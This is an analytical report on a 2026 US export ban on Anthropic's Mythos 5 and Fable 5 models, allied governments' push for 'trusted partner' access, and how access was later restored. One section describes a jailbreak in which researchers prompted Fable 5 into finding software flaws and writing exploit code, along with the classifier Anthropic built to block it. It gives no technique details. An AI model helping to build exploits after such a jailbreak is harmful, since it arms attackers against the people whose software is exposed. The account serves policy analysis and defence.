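Some allied leaders instead concluded from the ban that they should depend less on the United States. Carney said in a Dublin speech that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", Chan reported. The Next Web wrote that he also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical systems rely on one provider. In 2008, many banks were exposed to the same bad loans. If hospitals, banks and ministries all build on one model, they will similarly fail together when someone switches it off.

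Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said at the summit that Europe needed to catch up on technology, Rose reported. Thomas Regnier of the European Commission wanted Europe to be able to "act on its own terms", though he also insisted that Europe was a trusted partner. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europeans were anxious about relying on others and wanted to do something about it, "whatever that is".

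For people who think this way, the drawback of partner status is that a government applying for it accepts that Washington may decide who uses the best models. Al Majalla argued that this gives the United States new leverage, because it can also choose the purposes and conditions of that use. It could ask for something in return, such as looser European rules for American technology companies. Regnier seemed to have this in mind on 1 July, when he said of planned technology talks with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

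Trump's remarks did little to reassure allies. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios in an interview reported after the ban, and he said Europe was losing its way in business. Axios concluded that the administration now valued allies according to how much they could help the United States win the AI race. When the ban came, the EU had been preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals. It still joined, less than two weeks later.

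The French AI and Digital Council wanted Europe to build its own advanced models, not just products based on American ones. It also recommended that public bodies favour European suppliers and governments reserve part of Europe's publicly funded computing power for research on such models. It warned that hosting American services in French data centres would not be enough, because the provider could still switch them off. It saw one opportunity in the ban, because foreign researchers at American companies might now be willing to move.

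The Council listed earlier cases to show that the danger wasn't new. Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him in 2025. Those measures had named targets, whereas the Anthropic order applied to the citizens of every country, including America's closest allies.

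The best reply is that Europe couldn't replace Mythos any time soon. According to Stargardter, critics thought Europe was years behind its American rivals. New European data centres would also need advanced chips, probably from the American company Nvidia and from factories in Asia. Britain had set up a £500 million fund for its own AI developers before the ban, but the largest American companies spend far more. Kerry pointed out that 46 countries were already paying for about 135 projects to develop sovereign AI. He argued that no country, not even the United States or China, can supply every part of the technology alone, and that governments should choose carefully where to be independent.

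The allies also probably didn't depend heavily on the two models by 12 June. The Next Web wrote that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work, but it had been on sale for only three days. They may have tried it, but most could presumably go back to the version they had used the week before. The ban was more important as a warning about what could happen if access were cut off after several years of use.

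Washington could cut off an ally's access to a model whether or not the ally accepted partner status, because that power comes from American law and American companies' lead in AI. An ally could reasonably accept access while building its own systems, which was roughly the position of France, Canada and the European Commission. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, told Euronews that Europe should cooperate with the United States and Canada, "but from a position of strength".

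These two aims compete for money and attention. If a European bank can use Mythos, it has less reason to pay for a weaker European model, and the European developer has less revenue to spend on improving it. Governments could replace some of that revenue by buying from local firms themselves. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". He has an interest in governments doing this because Cohere sells the alternatives, but he fairly described what they had started to do.

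### Countries inside and outside the circle

A scheme for a "limited number" of partners would leave others out. Al Majalla argued that the scheme would divide the West into layers, with broad access for one ally, limited access for another and none for a third. Chatham House expected a scheme limited to certain countries to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with the models and those without.

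Britain's behaviour gives some support to the first concern. Starmer's government lobbied for its own exemption instead of waiting for a joint request. The exemption would have put British banks ahead of French and German ones. This was natural, since Britain had been testing American models for longer than the others. But if every ally bargains separately, Washington can ask each for more. Chatham House noted that the Trump administration prefers deals with individual partners to decisions in larger groups.

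Coverage of the summit contains no comparable statement on access from the leaders of Japan or Italy. Benifei is Italian but doesn't speak for the Italian government. Japan's largest banks had been asking for Mythos since May, but Japan may have preferred to continue its quiet approach through the US Treasury, which had at least brought an encouraging answer.

India and South Korea attended the summit as guests, not G7 members, but both were on the list of countries joining Glasswing in June. They could therefore be included if Anthropic based access on important software, but might be left out if Washington limited it to its closest allies. Silicon Canals, a small technology outlet, reported that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, joined Macron in asking what happens to an economy when a foreign government can switch off its AI. That would be the clearest sign of India's position,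 but it is hard to reconcile with Arthur Mensch's recollection that nobody at the lunch directly addressed the suspension.

France had made a point of including countries from outside the G7. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, describes how the five guest countries took part in the preparations and contributed to discussions of supply chains, development finance and digital governance. The paper describes this as a sign that the G7 was opening up, but questions how legitimate such selective cooperation would look to countries outside it. A scheme that restored access only for the six other members would have left the guests with less access than the G7 countries.

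The United Arab Emirates, which is not a G7 member, also claimed to be a trusted partner. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should help decide how to control these technologies, rather than simply have the rules imposed on them. His country also wanted an exemption from the restrictions. Washington and the Europeans might disagree about whether the UAE qualified, since neither had published a definition of trust.

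Denying countries access could seriously harm their security. They would still receive patches for widely used software, but attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic warned that models like Mythos make the time before a patch is installed more dangerous because they speed up turning a known flaw into an attack. A hospital in Nairobi with few security staff could therefore be at greater risk after an American company patches the software it uses, at least until the hospital installs the update.

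Excluded countries might also turn to Chinese models, which some already preferred, according to Chatham House. The French AI and Digital Council feared that advanced AI would become and remain a scarce resource controlled by a few, despite promises of "AI for all" at recent summits in Paris and Delhi.

Even so, inequality is a weak reason to give nobody access. Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos 5 to everyone, so it had to select recipients somehow, and keeping the model from French hospitals would not have made Kenyan ones safer. Inequality is a stronger objection to choosing partners by alliance. A Brazilian payment network with 100 million users would probably have no claim to access under a list of America's closest allies, though it would have a strong one under the criterion Anthropic described for Glasswing, which was how many people an attack would harm.

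## How did Washington use the phrase "trusted partners" when it eased the ban?

On Friday 26 June, eleven days after the dinner at Evian, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter exempting a group of "trusted partners" from his order. The letter let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 organisations, and by every account the partners were all American. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, which it also called trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Allied governments had pressed for this, but he reportedly did it mostly because of technical fixes and Anthropic's talks with officials.

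### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed the partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to these partners, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

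American organisations needed an exemption from a rule about foreigners because they had foreign staff, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of an organisation's employees was using the model. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff along with their employer, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation an account belonged to. The exemption let a French engineer at an exempted American company use Mythos 5 again, but it didn't cover French banks.

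In practice, the list also determined which American organisations could use the model. The export order of 12 June did not require a licence to serve an American utility whose staff were all citizens working in the United States, but Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for organisations that the government had approved.

Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so it stayed blocked. He wrote that the other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he also reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time". A hospital on the list could therefore lose the model again as abruptly as it had on 12 June.

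Officials had blamed the ban on a jailbreak of Fable 5, yet they eased it first for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach a hostile user. For Mythos 5, the main protection against this was presumably the list. He also cited "significant progress" in the talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, but gave no details.

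### Who was on the list?

Neither the government nor Anthropic published the annex. A source told Reuters, in a report republished by Hiru News, that it covered more than 100 companies and institutions, including many Fortune 500 companies and many members of Project Glasswing. Semafor reported that some of those covered were government agencies. Anthropic described the group as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

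No allied government or foreign company appears to have been among the trusted partners. Chatham House wrote that all the partners were from the United States. NPR, whose reporters had seen the letter, described "a small list of American companies, including their foreign staffers" in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*. Semafor wrote that foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get access. Nobody outside the talks can check every name without the annex, but these accounts agree with one another and with Anthropic's.

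About 200 organisations belonged to Glasswing in early June, so the letter restored access to Mythos for perhaps half of them at most. Listing only American organisations also let officials avoid another argument like the one over SK Telecom, the South Korean member they had suspected of ties to China.

The secrecy drew complaints at home. "No one knows how these companies are picked," said John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, who thought the arrangement gave the government too much power. Officials had not revealed their criteria, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). A foreign bank hoping to join the list later would therefore not have known what to change or prove.

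### How did this differ from the idea at Evian?

Like the arrangement diplomats had described to Reuters, Lutnick's letter exempted a limited number of users while the ban continued for everyone else. But the diplomats had in mind foreign countries or companies as partners, while Lutnick chose American organisations. Foreigners benefited only if they worked for one of those organisations or for Anthropic.

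European officials used the phrase in a more political sense. In a post quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and that it was and would remain a trusted partner. She was appealing to a long alliance that she thought entitled Europeans to better treatment. Lutnick applied the phrase to individual organisations that his government had approved, and coming from an allied country was not enough to qualify.

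He probably took the wording from Trump's executive order of 2 June rather than from the conversation at dinner. The order gives such partners early access partly to protect critical infrastructure, and Anthropic described the organisations in the annex in similar terms. The match is imperfect, though, because the order concerns unreleased models.

The letter showed that the exemption discussed at Evian was workable. Once Commerce was exempting named organisations, it could have added ENISA or a Japanese bank by changing the annex. Lutnick did not use this method to do what the diplomats wanted.

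### OpenAI's first 20 customers

OpenAI was under no export order, but it released GPT-5.6 that Friday in much the same way. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked for a limited release while the government worked out how to test new models, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

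OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Press reports described a larger government role than this wording suggests. Quartz reported that Altman had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios also reported, in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to face such tight limits.

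The concern was again hacking. On one test of how well models exploit software flaws, OpenAI found that Sol, the most powerful of the three versions of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Firefox browser and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome, it found bugs and some of the components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

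OpenAI wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". The company called the restriction a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later releases. On X, Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

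OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In between, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

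A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. That fairly describes the executive order, and OpenAI also called the step voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). But the government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, and OpenAI risked receiving a similar letter if it refused the request.

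The restriction on GPT-5.6 applied to everyone outside the group of 20, regardless of nationality, so an American start-up outside the group had to wait just as a German ministry did. OpenAI did not name the 20, so it is not known whether any were foreign.

### The letter of 30 June

In his next letter, on Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick wrote that after a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the passage from his post on X. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give either model to any foreigner, whether abroad or in the United States.

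But he attached conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic had made three commitments: to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

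*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, criticized these terms. It pointed out that Lutnick had set no criteria for reimposing controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and that Anthropic's customers had no say in the settlement. The firm's reading fits the wording, since almost anything could count as a change of circumstances.

Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and national security, was more positive and told Reuters that "there's now a process" for American models. His view seems generous, because the commitments came from one company and their exact terms were not public. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but said the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting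 export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He complained that the bureau that had stopped Fable and Mythos was also letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" about Glasswing's other members, domestic and foreign. Foreign members no longer faced a licence requirement, but they still did not have Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that this restored the situation before the ban, which was true only of Fable 5.

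### What Anthropic changed and promised

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had used a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

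This may not have removed much danger. Anthropic had said from the start that other models could find the same flaws, and its tests of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 confirmed this. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic explained the result by what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still can't get help with an attack. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers got answers only to requests within this margin. If that is right, the new classifier mostly blocked something that attackers could already do with other models.

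The government seems to have taken the problem more seriously. In *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official told Axios that Anthropic had sent engineers to Washington to prove it had already resolved everything. CAISI and the National Security Agency replied that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Yet Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps the testers thought the old safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

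Anthropic also announced four undertakings to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
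- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this was not entirely new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Anthropic did not publicly promise to hold back a model until officials approved it. But Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which suggests he saw approval as part of the arrangement.

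Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker much more capability than existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little effort to turn into a real attack, and was easy for others to find. Going by Anthropic's tests, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might still have disagreed with the score, but they and Anthropic would have been using the same criteria.

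### Did the talks at Evian make a difference?

On 1 July, Fable 5 became available again both in the United States and abroad, which gave allied governments part of what they had asked for. Most of the evidence suggests that this would have happened without the summit.

US officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz. Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on the weekend after the order, before the summit began. One of Axios' sources said Brown's technical knowledge let him go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The heads of the agencies involved gradually approved Anthropic's changes, and the release followed.

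Wingrove and Metz's sources said Amodei had stayed out of the talks with Commerce, which reduced friction. A source told Axios that nobody had ever replaced him. In both accounts, Brown dealt with the officials whose approval Anthropic needed.

The US official also told Axios that Amodei had realised the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied, in a call on the night of 12 June, that this was the goal. If so, the rule about foreigners was a legal way to withdraw the models from everyone. Exempting France would have defeated that purpose, while a fix that satisfied the testers would remove the reason for the ban in every country. This explains how officials handled Fable 5 better than how they handled Mythos 5, where they also cared who the users were.

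The allies kept up the pressure after Evian. Virkkunen visited Washington the following week and said she had raised the ban with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, which cited a Bloomberg report of 25 June. Lutnick eased the ban the next day, but he exempted only American organisations, so her visit probably doesn't explain his decision, despite the timing.

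Lutnick and Bessent had also been with Trump at the summit, so two of the officials most involved in the dispute had heard the allies in person. Axios mentioned an "international backlash" in its account of the models' return, but attributed their release to the technical changes. In announcing the two decisions, Lutnick and his department's spokesman talked about security and American leadership, not allies. They had little reason to admit giving in to foreign pressure, so their silence about it is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

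The order in which people regained access is better evidence. American organisations regained it first, followed by the general public in every country where Anthropic offered Fable 5. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5, the model that allied governments had probably wanted most. On 2 July, after the controls had ended, Axios reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

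The US government was also under heavy pressure at home, where security specialists had protested and an American customer had sued. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the longer American companies had no reliable way to release new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up. Anthropic had its own reason to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove pointed out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off.

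The allies may have had some influence on the decision to release Fable 5 worldwide. Lutnick could in theory have allowed it only for Americans, and the complaints at Evian made that option less attractive. But Anthropic had already found that it couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, so an American-only release would have been difficult anyway. At most, the summit probably gave officials one more reason to finish quickly.

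## Did allies get access after the summit?

Some allied organisations got access, but one at a time and usually after Americans. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, became available to everyone again on 1 July, which left open who outside the United States could use the restricted models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September. Britain's AI Security Institute lost its early access to new American models the same month and reportedly regained it in October. By November, organisations could apply for access to Anthropic's newest restricted model.

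None of this depended on the scheme that diplomats had discussed with Lutnick, and there is no evidence that the scheme was ever set up. No public American list, licence or agreement is known to name a country as a trusted partner.

### The EU gets Mythos 5

On 1 July, Thomas Regnier of the European Commission said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about getting access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Axios reported. He said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. If that model was as close to Mythos in ability as reported, the delay hurt the EU less than the headlines suggested.

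*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that the order had cut off ENISA, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the April preview of Mythos. At the start of June, sources at ENISA had described its access as unconfirmed, so the agency may have lost an offer of access rather than a working account.

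Regnier announced on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier.

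Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention Washington. Anthropic had said in July that it was coordinating with US officials over Glasswing's foreign members, so they probably knew about the offer and let it go ahead. The Commission may also have gained some leverage from the EU's AI Act, which was due to give it powers to demand access to models from 2 August, but Regnier did not attribute the result to those powers. An EU delegation had gone to the United States around the beginning of July to plan a regular dialogue on technology, which Axios expected to cover frontier models. That gave the Europeans another place to raise the matter, though nothing links the dialogue to ENISA's access.

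ENISA could now learn what Mythos could do and warn others, but it couldn't search a bank's private code unless the bank handed it over. By then ENISA was also one version behind, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use the new Mythos. In early September, foreigners could again buy the newest public model, Fable 5.1, but couldn't get the newest restricted one, even though the export controls had ended two months before.

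### Britain's testers lose their early look

Britain had been ahead of the other allies because developers voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test models before release. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had taken part in the talks that brought Fable 5 back.

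Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. In its announcement, it described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the government to reach "a broader set of domestic and international partners". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports two occasions within a month when Anthropic did not submit a model to the institute.

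A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first so that it could secure its own systems before partners got them. An official had given much the same reason in June for keeping Fable 5 restricted. On this account, Washington was delaying allies' access rather than refusing it. That policy is coherent if the wait is short. But a flaw in widely used software is as dangerous to Britain as to the United States, and British testers can't warn their government about a model they haven't seen.

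The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's tests of both Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards in the spring. The statement may be true of the models released after the ban.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and said the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Reuters version, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), is more cautious. It says American developers can now share models with Britain without getting into trouble with the administration, so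 the institute still depends on each company choosing to share.

Both accounts rely on the Telegraph. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the reversal is less well established than the original request, which a British official had confirmed. If the Telegraph was right, Britain regained access by negotiating on its own, as it had tried to do before Evian, and this did not help testers in Japan or Canada.

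That weekend, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Withholding a new model from British testers does little to prevent such theft, though it could reduce the number of people who might leak what the model can do.

### Who approves new partners?

The dispute over Britain's testers involved no export licence. After June, Washington mostly influenced access by making requests to companies, and outsiders had trouble finding out what the rules were.

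CNBC reported on 17 July 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for working with companies to find and fix software flaws. One source said the clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving who could get new models. A source also expected future releases to need explicit government approval for each group of partners, which left the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, in doubt.

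A White House official denied this and told CNBC that the companies decided the timing and scope of releases. The request about Britain two months later fits the anonymous sources' account better than it fits the denial, because officials told two companies which foreign body should wait, even though they may not have issued formal approvals.

The executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary framework for new models, including early access for "trusted partners". The framework was the obvious place to settle whether an ally could qualify. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete, but the administration wouldn't disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with invited companies the next day.

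People briefed on those meetings told Axios some of what the framework contains (*Scoop*, 2026). It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During a government review of up to 30 days, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which of its own employees can use it, and log who does. The sources couldn't say which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

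Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that only participating companies would receive the details, which left allies without them. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", though even American companies were confused about how it worked. Here, "trusted partner" means a company that gets a model before the public does.

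CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed in September that the administration had still not released the framework's text. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that sharing with Britain could resume. Two days later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even if the Telegraph's report was correct, it was unclear whether Britain had an exception or every allied government could now have the same arrangement. Because the framework is secret, an ally could also be on a list that nobody outside the process has seen.

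Washington was more open about trade in hardware and materials. *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 12 August 2026) reported that the State Department had launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies. The programme might help a friendly country build data centres, but it doesn't entitle anyone there to use Mythos.

### Applying for Mythos

Meanwhile, Anthropic was changing how organisations could get its restricted models. In August it published *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, an update on helping more security teams. In October it opened the application process it had promised in June. When it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it no longer described the restricted version as being for US organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that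 do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through one of two verification programmes.

This is closer to what foreign companies needed than anything the summit produced. A bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo can apply to Anthropic directly, without waiting for its government to become a partner. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the eligible users as "vetted organizations" and mentions no nationality requirement. That doesn't guarantee foreign applicants equal treatment, because Anthropic may still consult US officials about them. It is unclear how many of the European, British, Japanese and Canadian banks that wanted Mythos in the spring now have it.

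The restricted model costs the same as the public one, $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A bank therefore has no reason to choose the public version on price, though it still has to pay people to fix whatever Mythos finds.

Anthropic's test results give some idea of how much a delay in access matters. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, while Mythos 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier, scored 61.7 per cent. A defender with access only to the older version would have missed a substantial improvement, at least on that test.

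The same results suggest that strong cyber capability doesn't depend on access to Mythos. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper class of model, scored 67.6 per cent without its safeguards, higher than Mythos 5.1. Security teams can apply for Opus 5.5's advanced cyber abilities through the same programme. A foreign team with that version in November might have been about as well equipped as the American organisations that had exclusive access to Mythos 5.1 in September. However, Anthropic may leave more safeguards in place for vetted customers than it did in the test.

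Anthropic is also working on the data retention problem that had complicated its talks with the EU. It still keeps Mythos customers' traffic for 30 days by default. Under a planned alternative, which was not yet available in late November, the records would stay on the customer's infrastructure and automated monitoring would check them there. Until the alternative is available, some customers in the cybersecurity programme who already have agreements that Anthropic keeps none of their data can continue under those terms.

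On 30 November, Anthropic announced that verified US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud (US), a part of Amazon's cloud built for American government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A French ministry can't use that service and would have to apply through the general process.

### Macron's platform and the Paris Call

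Allied governments also pursued the wider cooperation that Macron had announced at Evian. He had said that ministers would meet in September to finalise his platform of democracies, and that the countries would take stock some months later. He also noted that France held the G7 presidency until the end of the year, which left ministers time to finish the work on AI. It is not certain that the September meeting went ahead.

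On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, another of Macron's initiatives. The call may have grown out of the platform, or the two may be separate projects. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) listed France and Canada among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

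The signatories promised to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither promise gives anyone the right to use a model. Outside testing could help bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, but a company that withheld a model at Washington's request could argue that testing was not appropriate yet. The alerts may be more useful, since a hospital without Mythos could learn from them that attackers were misusing a model and what to watch for.

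The absence of the United States matters most for access, because Lutnick's Commerce Department can still reimpose its licence requirement, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have to obey it regardless of what they had signed in Paris. Macron had hoped that common standards would make the United States more willing to share its models, but it has not accepted these standards.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The list doesn't include access to restricted models, although "beneficial use" is vague enough that a country without access could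 try to raise the issue there.

The G20 would be an awkward place to negotiate a trusted-partner scheme because its members include China and Russia, whose intelligence services Lutnick's letter had warned about. But the G20 also includes Brazil, India and South Korea, which the G7 had invited only as guests, so the compact could still bring them into the discussion of independent checks.

### Models that Washington can't switch off

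An ally that doesn't want to depend on American permission can use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Nobody can then switch the model off remotely, and a bank that runs it on its own computers can keep its data private, including any list of the bank's weaknesses.

The strongest of these models are Chinese. On 17 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had defended the ban in June, called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". By 3 December the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. He based the estimate on scores from the testing firm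 Artificial Analysis.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the skill the allies wanted Mythos for. Epoch AI estimated on 16 October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months. The best open models would then have been roughly level with the closed models of mid-March to mid-April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so by the autumn a bank may have been able to download an open model close to the one European officials were requesting in May.

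Attackers could download the open model too, and they can remove any safeguards. This weakens the case for keeping the April model from allied banks, because the secrecy no longer protects much. A bank relying on open models also lacks the head start over criminals that Glasswing was meant to give. ENISA got Mythos 5 three months late, but still sooner than an open model of similar skill was likely to appear.

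A large open model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight, far more than an ordinary office server has. A large bank can afford the hardware or rent it from a local cloud company, but a small hospital would probably need someone else to run the model. A government may also hesitate to let a Chinese model examine its power grid. Keeping the model offline would stop it from sending data out, but it could still overlook a flaw that its developer had trained it to ignore. There is no evidence here that Kimi does this, but it would be hard to rule out.

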